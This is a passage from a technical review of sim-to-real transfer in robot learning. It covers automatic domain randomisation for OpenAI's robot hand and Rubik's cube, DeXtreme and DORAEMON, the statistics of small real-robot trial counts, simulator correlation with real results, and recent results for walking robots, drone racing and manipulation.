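| ADR, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fairest comparison is between the manual policy and the large ADR policy, because both trained for the same time with the same settings apart from the ranges. The manual policy did slightly better in simulation, with 42.5 successes against 40.5, but much worse on the robot, with 2.7 against 13.3. The simulated scores therefore did not show which policy would transfer better.

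The manual policy was at a disadvantage, however, because it used ranges that the team had tuned for the 2018 hardware and simulator, and both had since changed. The 2018 policy fell from 18.8 successes to 4.0 on the new setup. The comparison shows that manually tuned ranges can become outdated when the equipment changes, but not that ADR would beat ranges freshly tuned for the new equipment. On its original setup, the 2018 policy had a higher average than the large and XL policies, and only the XXL policy beat it.

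Throughout the ADR results, policies trained on wider ranges transferred better, but they had also trained more. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots from a single training run, and the XL and XXL policies trained for longer on more computers. The XXL policy's success may be partly due to the extra training.

A separate experiment tested whether widening the ranges gradually mattered, or only the final ranges. Akkaya and colleagues took the ranges that ADR had reached at four stages and trained new policies from scratch on each set, keeping the ranges fixed. In sim-to-sim tests, all of these policies improved more slowly than one trained with ADR, and progress was slower with wider fixed ranges, so starting with an easy problem evidently helps. The team did not run the policies from this experiment on the robot.

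### Results with the Rubik's cube

In the cube trials, the hand started with a solved cube and scrambled it by following a fixed sequence of 26 quarter turns and 17 flips. This is about as hard as solving a cube scrambled that way, and the researchers didn't have to scramble a cube correctly before each trial. A full scramble required 43 successful moves, and half a scramble required 22. A trial ended if the hand dropped the cube, spent 128 seconds on one move or made 50 successful moves.

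| Policy | How it measured the face angles | Average successful moves | Half scramble completed | Full scramble completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual randomisation | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, about two weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, XL | Sensors in the cube | 17.8 | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| ADR, XXL | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
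| ADR, XXL | Cameras | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Even the version that used cameras to measure the face angles relied on motion capture for the fingertips.

A few more or fewer moves would have changed the success rates noticeably. In the XXL policy's ten trials with the sensor-equipped cube, two ended at 22 moves, the minimum for half a scramble, and another ended at 21. One ended at 42, one move short of a full scramble. The hand made 268 successful moves and failed eight times, a failure rate of about 3% per move. If every move carried the same risk, the hand would complete the 43 moves of a full scramble about 28% of the time, so a long task needs very reliable individual moves.

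The XL and XXL policies had almost the same entropy on this task, 0.467 and 0.479, so typical range widths differed by about 1%. That can hardly explain the difference between 17.8 and 26.8 moves. Longer training may have helped, or the difference may be due to chance in so few trials.

The researchers also tested the hand under disturbances that had not been part of its training. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and prodded the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy could still turn faces and flip the cube in every case. But the team did not measure how much the disturbances hurt its performance, so these trials show only that they did not stop it completely.

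### Adapting while the policy runs

Akkaya and colleagues argue that ADR taught the policy to learn about its surroundings as it worked, which they call "emergent meta-learning". The network's weights stay fixed after training, and only the contents of its memory change. In effect, the policy performs system identification while it runs, although nobody programmed it to.

They tested this in 10,000 simulated trials in which the hand's only task was to flip the cube 50 times in a row. The average time per flip fell over the first few flips and settled at about 4 seconds, roughly 1.6 seconds less than the first flip took. They averaged only the trials that reached 50 flips. Otherwise, trials in the most difficult simulators would have dropped out of the average along the way, and the policy would have appeared to improve even if it had learned nothing.

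Part of the early improvement has a simpler explanation. The cube started in a random position, and after a few flips it was in one that suited the hand better. The researchers therefore interrupted the trials after the 10th and 30th flips in three ways:

- **Erasing the memory.** The next flips took longer, and then the time fell again. The physics had not changed, so the delay must have come from the loss of stored information. The hand hardly ever failed after this interruption, because the cube was already well placed.
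- **Changing the physics.** The time per flip again rose and fell. The policy failed more often than after losing its memory, probably because it was still acting on what it had learned about the old physics.
- **Disabling a joint.** Failures jumped and then became less frequent. The policy never quite caught up with its performance in trials where the joint had been broken from the start, and a broken joint always left it worse than an intact hand.

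The team also trained a small network to predict, from the policy's memory, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average. At the start of a trial it did little better than guessing, but within about five seconds it was right more than 80% of the time. Predictions of the cube's mass were right only 50–60% of the time, perhaps because mass matters less when the hand turns a face. For the block policies, size predictions were more accurate with wider training ranges, rising from 68% for the small ADR policy to 83% for the XL one.

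These results are good evidence that the policy adapts to its simulator, but weaker evidence that it adapts to the real hand, because all the interruptions and memory tests took place in simulation. The memoryless policy's poor result on the real hand in 2018 also suggests that policies with memory adapt to it, but the 2019 experiments did not test a memoryless policy on the robot.

### The dispute over "solving" the cube

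OpenAI's 2019 public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand*, began by saying that the company had trained neural networks to "solve the Rubik's Cube" with a human-like hand. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, called the announcement misleading. His main objection, according to Design News' *Rubik's Cube-Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community*, was that an existing algorithm had worked out the solution. Liang and Kurenkov likewise stressed in *OpenAI's dexterous robotic hand* that the project was about manipulating the cube, and they described the approach as largely the same as in 2018 apart from automatic domain randomization (ADR).

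Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that he was "surprised and saddened by all the bad faith criticism". Marcus answered, "It's not bad faith, it's facts." The Next Web's *Why a robot that can solve Rubik's Cube one-handed has the AI community at war* also quotes Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, who found the research interesting but objected to "weapons-grade press releases" as the main way of publicising it.

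The announcement did disclose the point that Marcus raised, naming Kociemba's algorithm further down as the source of the solution steps. But readers who saw only the title and opening sentence could easily think that the networks had learned the puzzle, and the Washington Post's headline said that the hand had learned to solve it "on its own". OpenAI also gave success rates of 60%, and 20% for the hardest scrambles, but these came from the sensor-equipped cube. When the cameras had to measure the face angles, the hand completed no full scramble.

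For sim-to-real transfer, the solver matters less than the sensors. Replacing cameras with sensors made the transfer easier because it removed one difference between simulation and reality. Calculating the moves is the same task in a simulator as in a laboratory, so using a trained network for it would not have made the transfer harder.

### DeXtreme: ADR on a cheaper hand

In *DeXtreme*, Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022) applied ADR to the block task with much simpler equipment. Their Allegro Hand has four fingers and costs about a tenth as much as the Shadow hand. Three ordinary cameras tracked the block without motion capture. Training took two and a half days on eight graphics processors, each simulating 16,384 hands at once.

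They adjusted the algorithm to suit this setup. In 40% of the simulated hands, they tested one parameter at a bound of its range. A bound moved outwards when the average rose above 20 successes and inwards when it fell below 5, and each parameter had its own step size. The range for the block's friction widened from between 0.3 and 0.9 times its normal value to between 0.01 and 1.6 times. The maximum chance that a command would arrive late rose from 5% to 31%. Mass and size kept their original ranges because the simulator could not change them during training.

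Handa and colleagues tested an ADR policy and a manually randomised one, each on three different days with ten trials a day. The ADR policy averaged 27.8, 26.6 and 20.8 successes, and the manual policy averaged 14.8, 11.9 and 10.0. The manual policy is a better baseline than OpenAI's because the team had tuned its ranges for the hand they were using, but it trained for only 34 hours, against 60 for the ADR policy.

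A few very long trials also raised the ADR averages. The best reached 112 successes, since trials were not capped at 50. The medians were closer together than the averages, at 14, 20.5 and 12 for ADR and 14.5, 9.5 and 9.5 for manual randomisation. The manual policy often left the block stuck in one position, whereas the ADR policy could usually free it.

Handa and colleagues also describe weaknesses in ADR. It tests one bound at a time and treats the parameters as independent, so it has no record of which combinations are difficult. A policy may cope with a slippery block and with late commands but not with both together. The result can also depend on which ranges grow first, because a policy may get better at one kind of variation at the expense of another. To reduce this problem, the team ran ADR separately on each of the eight processors, which produced eight different sets of ranges.

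They add that entropy is only a rough measure of how hard the training conditions are, since widening one range may make the task much harder while widening another may make no difference. Policies trained with the same randomisation but different random starting weights also performed equally well in simulation but quite differently on the real hand.

Researchers still use both the algorithm and its measure. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), a study of how simulated hands explore possible movements, trains policies on the DeXtreme task with ADR and reports each policy's progress in nats per dimension.

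### Maximising entropy directly

ADR spends about half of its episodes at the edges of the ranges, and it can only use uniform distributions, in which every value between the bounds is equally likely. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, proposed a method without either restriction, called DORAEMON. It makes entropy the goal and treats success as a condition:

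maximise H(p) subject to G(π, p) ≥ α and KL(p ‖ p_old) ≤ ε

Here p is the distribution of simulator parameters, H(p) is its entropy, and G(π, p) is the probability that policy π succeeds when the parameters come from p. The engineer defines success for the task and chooses the minimum success rate α. As in SimOpt, the KL limit keeps each change to the distribution small.

To decide whether it can widen the distribution, the program needs to know how often the policy would succeed under the new one. It estimates this from episodes it has already run for training, giving more weight to those that the new distribution would make more common:

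Ĝ = (1/K) Σₖ [p_new(ξₖ)/p_old(ξₖ)]·σₖ

where K is the number of episodes, ξₖ the parameters of episode k, and σₖ is 1 if that episode succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Suppose 80% of training episodes have low friction, where the policy succeeds 90% of the time, and 20% have high friction, where it succeeds 50% of the time. The overall success rate is 82%. An even split between low and high friction would have the highest entropy. To estimate the success rate under that split, the program multiplies the weight of each low-friction episode by 0.625 and of each high-friction episode by 2.5, which gives 70%. If α is 75%, the program can't use the even split, but it can move to 65% low and 35% high friction, where the estimate is 76%. As the policy improves with high friction, the distribution can become more even.

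The estimate can be too high, because it relies on old episodes and the new distribution may favour parameters that few of those episodes covered. If the success rate falls below α, the program searches for a nearby distribution with a higher estimated rate, even if its entropy is lower. Tiboni and colleagues found this step essential for recovering after the distribution had grown too wide.

In the researchers' simulated tests, DORAEMON produced policies that worked across a wider range of physics than ADR did, and needed fewer episodes. They also used it to train a seven-jointed robot arm to push a box whose weight, centre of mass and contact with the table were unknown, and the policy transferred to the real arm without further training. An engineer must still decide which parameters to vary and what counts as success, and like ADR, the method uses no information about which values are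 realistic.

Some researchers now use language models for part of that work. He and Xu describe DrEureka, in which a language model writes the reward function and the randomisation ranges. Its designs matched those of human experts, and it trained a four-legged robot to balance on a yoga ball. But He and Xu conclude that engineers still choose ranges largely by trial and error, and they leave open whether language models should make these choices where safety is at stake.

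## Measuring whether a transfer worked

Trials on real robots are slow and need supervision, so most claims of successful transfer rest on very few of them. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, reviewed 113 papers on multi-fingered robot hands. Of the 89 with real-robot experiments, 19 did not give the number of trials. Among those that gave a count for each task or condition, the most common number was ten. A success rate from ten trials can vary a lot by chance, and it also depends on which policies the researchers tested and which trials they counted.

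### Choosing policies and counting trials

Researchers often train several policies and report the best one. Suppose five policies would each succeed half the time in the long run, and each gets ten real trials. The highest of the five scores will average 68%, purely by luck. To avoid this, researchers can choose a policy first and then score it on fresh trials.

Handa and colleagues found that policies trained in the same way can perform quite differently on a real robot, so a good result from one policy is weak evidence for the training method.

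The definition of success matters too. Visual adaptation improved the two-object results of Sadeghi and colleagues only because near approaches counted as successes.

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) recommends reporting the experimental conditions, several measures besides the success rate, a statistical analysis and a description of the failures. It also advises researchers to write down the success criterion before the trials and have someone else score them. The scorer should not know which policy is running, and trials of different policies should alternate within one session so that a change in the hardware affects all the policies.

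Some teams leave failed trials out of their results. *AutoEval* (2025) describes a robot station that tests policies around the clock, resets the scene by itself and judges success with a trained network. If a motor fails, the station repeats the trial and reports only the repeat. Motors often failed because the arm had hit something hard, so this rule could exclude some of the worst attempts by policies that move the arm roughly.

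*AutoEval* reports that people stepped in three times during about 850 trials over 24 hours. Without such a count, readers cannot tell how well a controller would work alone.

### Comparisons and changes to the test setting

A high real-world score does not show that a remedy for the reality gap worked unless direct transfer, without the remedy, scored lower. Peng and colleagues' puck-pushing result is informative because their policy trained without randomisation failed every time.

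Comparing a learned controller with a conventional one tests whether the learned controller is worth using at all. The comparison is fair only if engineers have tuned the conventional controller for the same task. Sadeghi and colleagues had no such baseline, because standard camera-steering methods need information that was not available in their task.

Researchers sometimes make the real setting easier too. Kadian and colleagues replaced their navigation robot's arm with a laser scanner, which reduced the error in the robot's estimated position from about 40 cm to 7 cm. They used tall cardboard boxes as obstacles because both the scanner and the camera could detect them easily. These were sensible choices for comparing simulation with reality, but the scores do not show how well the robot would navigate among chairs and tables with its original sensors.

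### The uncertainty in a small sample

A confidence interval gives the range of long-run success rates that are reasonably compatible with the observed result. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For s successes in n trials, its limits are

[2s + z² ± z·√(4s(n − s)/n + z²)] / [2(n + z²)]

where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.

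For 13 successes in 24 trials, the formula gives an interval of (29.84 ± 10.31)/55.68, or 35% to 72%. The table lists intervals calculated the same way for several results from earlier sections.

| Result | Successes | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi et al., two objects, simulation only | 13 of 24 | 54% | 35–72% |
| Sadeghi et al., two objects, after visual adaptation | 17 of 24 | 71% | 51–85% |
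| OpenAI, full scramble, sensors in the cube | 2 of 10 | 20% | 6–51% |
| OpenAI, full scramble, cameras | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| Jakobi, T-maze | 60 of 60 | 100% | 94–100% |

The 20% success rate for the Rubik's cube is therefore compatible with a hand that completes anywhere from one in 17 full scrambles to half of them. Even Jakobi's perfect record allows for a failure rate of up to 6%.

Overlapping intervals do not show whether two controllers differ, so the comparison needs its own test. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both controllers were equally good. That probability is about 37% for 13 against 17 successes in 24 trials each, and 47% for 2 against 0 in ten trials each. Researchers conventionally look for less than 5%, so neither comparison shows a reliable difference.

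Detecting moderate improvements takes much larger samples. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent trials per policy. Trials that share a setup or an operator may not be independent, in which case they provide less information than the same number of independent trials. Sadeghi and colleagues' 42 arrangements, for instance, shared 18 camera viewpoints.

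Graded scores can reduce the number of trials needed to compare policies, because they distinguish a policy that nearly finishes from one that never moves. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) introduces a statistical test for such scores. Abuelsamen cites a comparison that needed 80 trials when researchers recorded only success or failure, but 18 when they graded progress. For the Rubik's cube, the number of moves completed is more informative than the number of full scrambles.

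### Head-to-head trials

Sadeghi and colleagues tested both controllers on the same arrangements, so neither could get an easier set. Only the arrangements where one controller succeeds and the other fails give evidence about which is better.

Let b be the number of arrangements where only the adapted controller succeeded, and c the number where only the simulation-only controller did. If the two were equally good, each of these b + c results would be equally likely to favor either controller. McNemar's exact test gives the probability that a split at least as uneven as b to c would then arise by chance.

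The totals of 17 and 13 show that b − c = 4, but not what b and c are. The split could be 4 to 0, which would arise by chance 12.5% of the time, or anything up to 11 to 7, which would arise 48% of the time. Identifying the split requires the outcome of every trial, and Sadeghi and colleagues published only totals. Here, though, even the most favourable split would miss the 5% standard.

Pairing the trials would not make the cube comparison conclusive either. With 2 successes against 0, the policies would differ in only two pairs, and both differences would favor the same policy half the time by chance alone. Abuelsamen calculates that detecting a 20-point difference in success rates takes about 57 pairs, assuming that the two policies get different results in 30% of them.

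### Why simulated scores can misrank policies

Running thousands of trials in simulation almost removes the small-sample uncertainty in a policy's simulated score. But the policy with the higher simulated score may still be worse in reality, as OpenAI found with its block policies.

A simulated test can rank policies wrongly because errors in the simulator affect them differently. A policy can score too high by exploiting an error, or too low because it depends on something the simulator renders badly. Abuelsamen cites a policy from the *AutoEval* experiments that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated attempts at a task and 47 of 50 real ones. A simulated test can also be so easy that every policy does well, which leaves only small differences to rank them by.

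Kadian and colleagues measured how well a simulator predicts real results. They tested nine navigation policies in three arrangements of a room, with five routes in each and three attempts at every route. This made 405 real runs, and they repeated them all in a 3D scan of the same room. They then calculated the sim-to-real correlation coefficient:

SRCC = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

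Here xᵢ is policy i's average score in simulation, yᵢ is its average score in reality, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all policies. This is the Pearson correlation. A value of 1 means the real scores rise in a straight line with the simulated ones, and a value near 0 means the simulated scores are almost useless for predicting the real ones.

With the simulator's original settings, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every policy succeeded almost all the time in simulation, but real success rates varied widely. For the score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator put 9 of the 36 pairs of policies in the wrong order.

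Kadian and colleagues then kept the policies fixed and changed the simulator used to test them. They tried it with and without sliding along walls, and with eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best setting, which had no sliding and no movement error, raised the correlations to 0.84 for success and 0.875 for the route score, and reduced the wrongly ordered pairs to five. The fact that simulation worked best without movement error suggests that their model of that error did not match the robot.

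They chose the best of these 22 settings using the same nine policies and room in which they reported the improvement, so the new correlations may be too high. Nine policies also give an imprecise estimate. By a standard approximation, the 95% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.90 for the original route-score correlation and from 0.50 to 0.97 for the improved one. Removing the sliding was still well justified because it corrected a known error.

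Performance in simulation and in reality can be highly correlated even when the gap between them is large. If three policies succeed 80%, 85% and 90% of the time in simulation but 20%, 25% and 30% in reality, the correlation is 1. The simulator ranks the policies correctly but is very misleading about whether any of them is ready to use.

### Recent tests of simulators

Simulators predict real results best when they closely copy the real test. In *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), scores on a general set of simulated tasks had a correlation of −0.475 with real results, so policies that did better in simulation tended to do worse on robots. Scores in a simulation of the actual experiments had a correlation of 0.895. Since 2025, much of the work comparing simulated and real results has concerned general-purpose robot policies that follow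 written instructions.

*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds such copies from short videos of real scenes. It compares policies in six scenes, with 20 real attempts per policy in each. The correlation between simulated and real results averaged 0.9 and was 0.81 in the worst scene. On LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks, nearly all of these policies scored between 90% and 95%, although some were much better than others on the real robot.

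Jain and colleagues first train each policy a little further on about 350 demonstrations in other simulated scenes, so that it is less sensitive to small differences in lighting and shadow. Without this step, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies, but too much extra training also lowered it. They say that their simulator does not replace real tests, particularly for soft objects and complicated contact.

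They also report mean maximum rank violation, which measures how serious the ranking errors are. For each policy, it takes the largest difference in real performance between that policy and any other that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences over all policies. Suppose three policies have real success rates of 80%, 70% and 20%. If the simulator swaps the top two, the measure is (0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.07. If it swaps the bottom two, the measure rises to about 0.33, because using the simulator to choose between them would lower the real success rate by 50 percentage points instead of 10.

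Some teams have reported higher correlations. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports 0.96 for picking up objects, based on a comparison with 752 real trials. Its results for opening and closing things are less certain because there were fewer real trials. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports 0.989 across eight policies for a simulator that is itself a neural network. Jain and colleagues had less success with a network of this kind, which ranked policies wrongly and often produced false images when the robot touched objects.

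A simulator may also predict the effect of one change in conditions but not another. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot, using five policies and nine tasks. The table gives rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the policies.

| Simulator | Changed appearance | Changed layout | Reworded instructions | Unfamiliar objects | Average |
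|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Arena | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.575 |
| SIMPLER | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | – | 0.40 |
| REALM | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.70 |

VLA-Arena's ranking of the policies was perfect when the researchers reworded the instructions but uninformative when they changed the scene's appearance. With only five policies, swapping two in the ranking can change these figures a lot. Further training in REALM raised its average from 0.70 to 0.875.

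The correlation also depends on what researchers compare. *X2Real* reports 0.96 for general handling tasks and 0.74 across all its tasks, but these figures compare tasks for a single policy. They measure how well the simulator predicts which tasks are hard, not which of two policies is better. The policy succeeded at putting a spoon in a bowl both in simulation and in reality, but in different ways.

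### Correcting simulated scores with real trials

Researchers can use an imperfect simulator without trusting its scores. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, run a policy on many simulated objects and test a random subset on the real robot too. In its simplest form, their estimate is

real score ≈ average simulated score + average of (real − simulated) over the paired tests

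If the policy averages 0.70 in simulation and scores 0.10 lower on the real robot in the paired tests, the estimate of its real-world performance is 0.60. The method also gives a confidence interval that remains valid however bad the simulator is, although a bad simulator makes the interval wider because the differences between real and simulated scores vary more.

In pick-and-place tests, the method saved 20–25% of the real trials when the correlation between paired scores was 0.59 or 0.72. In another test the correlation was about −0.05, and the simulations saved no real trials. Even with a fairly good simulator, most of the real trials were still necessary.

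### Failures that appear later

A short test can miss changes in the equipment. Aljalbout and colleagues list wear, material fatigue and temperature among the effects that simulators usually omit. The *AutoEval* team ran one policy through nine consecutive rounds of 50 trials. The policy's scores were steady for the first seven rounds, then fell after about eight hours, which the team attributed to overheated motors. The team now pauses testing for 20 minutes every six hours. Scores for OpenAI's 2018 block policy fell much more when OpenAI reran it a year later on altered hardware.

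Conditions outside the test set can cause larger failures. Abuelsamen cites The Colosseum, a set of tests for robot arms, where changing one feature of the scene reduced success by a third to a half, and changing all the features together reduced it by more than three-quarters. In another set of tests, the policy that did best under normal conditions was no longer the best after several changes.

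More trials under the same conditions do not reveal these failures. A hundred attempts with five objects give a good estimate for those five but little information about a sixth. Of the 40 papers in Abuelsamen's review that report how many unfamiliar objects they tested, half used ten or fewer. For a traffic controller, the equivalent of new objects would be new junctions, days and weather. Repeated runs of one rush hour could not replace them.

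### A checklist for any controller trained in simulation

1. How many real trials were there, across how many places, objects and days, and how wide is the confidence interval?
2. How many policies did the team train, and did the chosen one get fresh trials?
3. Who defined and scored success, when did they define it, and which trials did they exclude?
4. How did a directly transferred policy do under the same real conditions?
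5. How did a well-tuned conventional controller do?
6. Did anyone add sensors or simplify the surroundings for the test?
7. How often did a person intervene, reset the system or repair it?
8. If the evidence comes from a simulator, how well has it predicted real results for similar policies and conditions?
9. How long did the controller run, and how did it perform after the equipment or conditions changed?

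## What has transferred in robotics and what has not

Policies trained in simulation now control real walking and flying robots well, often with little or no real-world training data. Policies for handling objects transfer less reliably, and some of the newest still fail in more than half of their real-world trials. Success rates from different laboratories are hard to compare because each team chooses its own tasks and criteria for success. Comparisons within one project, either between simulation and reality or between two training methods, are better evidence.

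### Walking robots

Transfer succeeded first on four-legged robots. By 2021, ANYmal had walked through mud and snow, and the smaller A1 had crossed sand and oil using Rapid Motor Adaptation, both with policies trained only in simulation. Training also became faster. He and Xu cite work from 2022 that trained walking policies by simulating thousands of ANYmal robots at once. Training took under four minutes for flat ground and about twenty minutes for rough ground, and the policies worked on the physical robot.

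Two-legged robots fall more easily, but similar methods have worked for them. He and Xu describe a 2024 policy with memory that let Digit, a human-sized robot, walk outdoors with no real-world training. In *World-Model-Augmented Visual Locomotion for Humanoids on Foothold-Constrained Terrain* (2026), a Unitree G1 humanoid had to cross stepping stones, stairs, gaps and narrow beams. It succeeded in 37 of 40 trials (95% interval 80–97%) without any tuning after simulation. The policy, WM-LOCO, used a depth camera and the robot's joint and body sensors. Its developers have not tried it outdoors or on stones of different heights.

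Other recent humanoid results are based on less testing. In *AnSER* (2026), a G1 made five walks totalling about 513 seconds. Its feet followed their intended paths about as closely as in simulation, but its centre of mass strayed further than it had in simulation. The open-source humanoid in *Arcadian* (2026) walked across a room, turned round and came back. Its developers call the walking "not yet perfect".

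*Sim-to-Real Transfer for Locomotion Tasks on Legged Robots* (Scheuch, 2025) surveyed more than 250 papers and found domain randomisation in over 80 working systems. Successful projects usually combined it with other methods, such as system identification.

### Drone racing against human champions

The best-known transfer result outside walking is Swift, a racing drone that Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) describe in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*. Swift flew using only its own camera, motion sensors and computer. It raced three human champions in June 2022 in a hangar near Zurich, according to the University of Zurich's statement *Drone race*. The first drone to complete three 75-metre laps through seven gates won. The pilots had a week to practise and flew drones of the same weight, shape and power as Swift.

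Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. It also set the fastest time, by half a second. Overall it won 15 of 25 races, which gives a 95% interval of about 41–77% for its win rate. Swift could therefore compete with champions, but there were too few races to show that it would usually beat them.

The policy first trained for 50 minutes in a simulator that modelled the drone's aerodynamics, battery and motor controller. It then flew three full runs on the real course, about 50 seconds in all, while motion-capture cameras recorded the drone's true position. The team used these recordings to build one model of the errors in the drone's estimate of its own position and speed, and another of the errors in the simulated acceleration. They added both to the simulator and trained the policy further. They did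 not randomise the drone's physics. The project used more than 50 seconds of real data in total, because the team had also fitted the aerodynamic model to motion-capture flights on the same track.

Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift's method with three others in simulated tests: direct transfer, domain randomisation, and a conventional controller that followed a precomputed path. With realistic aerodynamics or noisy sensing, none of the three completed a lap, while Swift's method still worked. To make the comparison fairer, the team gave the other methods the same model of sensing errors. Those methods then got further round the track, but only Swift's method finished reliably.

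Of Swift's ten defeats, four came from hitting the opponent, four from hitting a gate and two from being slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it could not give way or take fewer risks when it was ahead. It also relied on the lighting staying the same as in training, and it had not learned to recover from a crash, which human pilots can do if the drone still flies. But it responded in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for an expert pilot, and it could measure accelerations that a pilot on the ground cannot feel.

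Later, *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addressed the problem of opponents by training policies to race other drones. In time trials, the policy's best lap was 5.10 seconds and a champion-level pilot's was 5.19. Autonomous racing has also moved beyond the laboratory. *MonoRace* (2026) describes an April 2025 competition in Abu Dhabi with a $1 million prize pool.

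### Robot hands and humanoids that handle objects

A humanoid that walks well may still handle objects poorly. *HUMANO* (2026) tested a G1 humanoid on picking up an apple, pushing a chair, putting a banana on a tray and moving a basket. The researchers trained three policies on 40 simulated demonstrations of each task. The best policy succeeded in 72.5% of simulated trials but only 45% of real ones (18 of 40).

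Grasping alone can work much better. *DexFormer 2.0* (2026) used teacher-student training, with a student that saw the object through two depth cameras. The student grasped objects in 23 of 25 real trials with a robot hand included in the teacher's training, and in 17 of 25 with a hand the teacher had never used. The policy had to do only part of the job, because a fixed program took over once the object was in position and held, lifted and released it. In *SynManDex* (2026), a two-armed robot grasped and lifted objects in 25 of 30 trials. It failed when a rim slipped, when the object turned as the fingers touched it, or when the cameras couldn't see the handle.

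The highest success rate comes from *Video2Sim2Real* (2026), whose method starts from a video of a person doing the task. Its policies averaged 95.7% over seven tasks, each tested with ten object positions within a limited area around the original one. Policies trained by reinforcement learning alone, controlling only the fingers, succeeded in 16 of 35 trials. The hand often touched the object without holding it firmly. When reinforcement learning also controlled the arm, the policies were difficult to run safely on the robot.

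Adding real data still helps a lot. *DEXTERA* (2026) compared simulation-only training with training on a mix of simulated and real demonstrations, using three types of policy on six combinations of task and robot. The three types succeeded in 35.0%, 15.8% and 36.7% of real-world attempts with simulation alone, and in 62.5%, 55.8% and 67.5% with real demonstrations added. The mix did better in 17 of the 18 comparisons.

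Some projects report no figures for transfer. *HandsOn* (2026) includes videos of real robot hands carrying objects after training on simulated demonstrations, but it does not present them as a scored evaluation or use them to measure transfer.

### More than 10,000 trials with real arms

Most of these projects tested a complete method, so it is hard to tell which parts helped. In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) changed one part of the training at a time and ran more than 10,000 trials on real robot arms. Their policy was a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements. In most experiments, it learned each task by imitating 100 simulated demonstrations and no real ones.

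The five tasks were pressing a bell, putting a cup on a coaster, hitting a block with a hammer, stacking two bowls and picking up two bottles, one with each arm. For every version of the training, the team ran 260 real trials per task, or 520 for the cup. Some trials used a plain scene, and in others the team changed the background, lighting or objects, or added up to eight distractors.

**Randomisation.** The first experiment varied five features of the simulated scenes. The table gives real success rates averaged over the five tasks.

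| What varied during training | Real success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.2% |
| Distractors | 8.4% |
| Lighting | 12.9% |
| Background | 15.4% |
| Camera position | 20.8% |
| Table height | 26.6% |
| Table height, camera and background | 34.2% |
| All five | 37.8% |

The table height varied by only 3 cm either way and the camera position by up to 1 cm, yet these variations helped more than using thousands of background textures. Jin and colleagues suggest that the variations teach the policy to connect what it sees with how it must move. Tobin and colleagues had found textures more important than camera position, but they kept the table height fixed, and their network only had to locate an object. The newer model also uses visual networks pretrained on large image collections, which may make it less sensitive to colour and lighting from the start.

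Drawing a new camera position at every step, instead of once per attempt, also raised the real-world success rate by about six percentage points on average. Changing the background at every step gave a similar gain, but changing the lighting that often gave less than one point.

The team then kept all five features varied and changed the image quality. Average success was 15.2% with basic graphics, 30.2% with ray tracing (which calculates how light travels through the scene), and 37.8% with more detailed ray tracing. The last step raised average success by 7.6 percentage points and success with the cup from 23% to 41%, though Jin and colleagues call the improvement marginal.

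One test of how much physics matters kept the best graphics but cut gravity to about 1/200 of its real strength and made surfaces almost frictionless. Average success fell only from 37.8% to 30.1%. Success barely changed with the bowls (63% to 59%), but it halved with the bottles (24% to 12%) and fell from 12% to 3% with the hammer.

These policies learned by copying recorded movements, which may explain why such extreme errors in the simulated physics affected performance so little. An arm's path towards a bell is much the same whatever the strength of gravity. A policy trained by reinforcement learning would have had more chance to exploit the false physics, but the team did not test reinforcement learning with these errors.

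**Reinforcement learning.** In the last experiment, the team changed the model's output format and retrained the model on 100 demonstrations per task from an unvaried simulator. Its real-world success rate was 5.6%. Adding reinforcement learning in the same simulator raised this to 33.4%, and randomising the scenes during reinforcement learning raised it to 42.8%. Reinforcement learning gave the policy many more simulated attempts, so the gain may come partly from the extra practice.

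The best policy still did far worse in reality than in simulation, where it succeeded 70.8% of the time in scenes with unfamiliar conditions. The gap was largest on the hammer task, with 72% success in simulation and 16% in reality. Clutter also remained a problem for the imitation policies trained with all five variations, which succeeded in about 51% of trials in the plain scene but 25% with distractors on the table.

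The many trials make each success rate precise, but they don't show how much the results would change if the team retrained the same policy. The experiment also included no policy trained on real demonstrations, so it can't show how much using simulation reduced performance.

### Failures and limits

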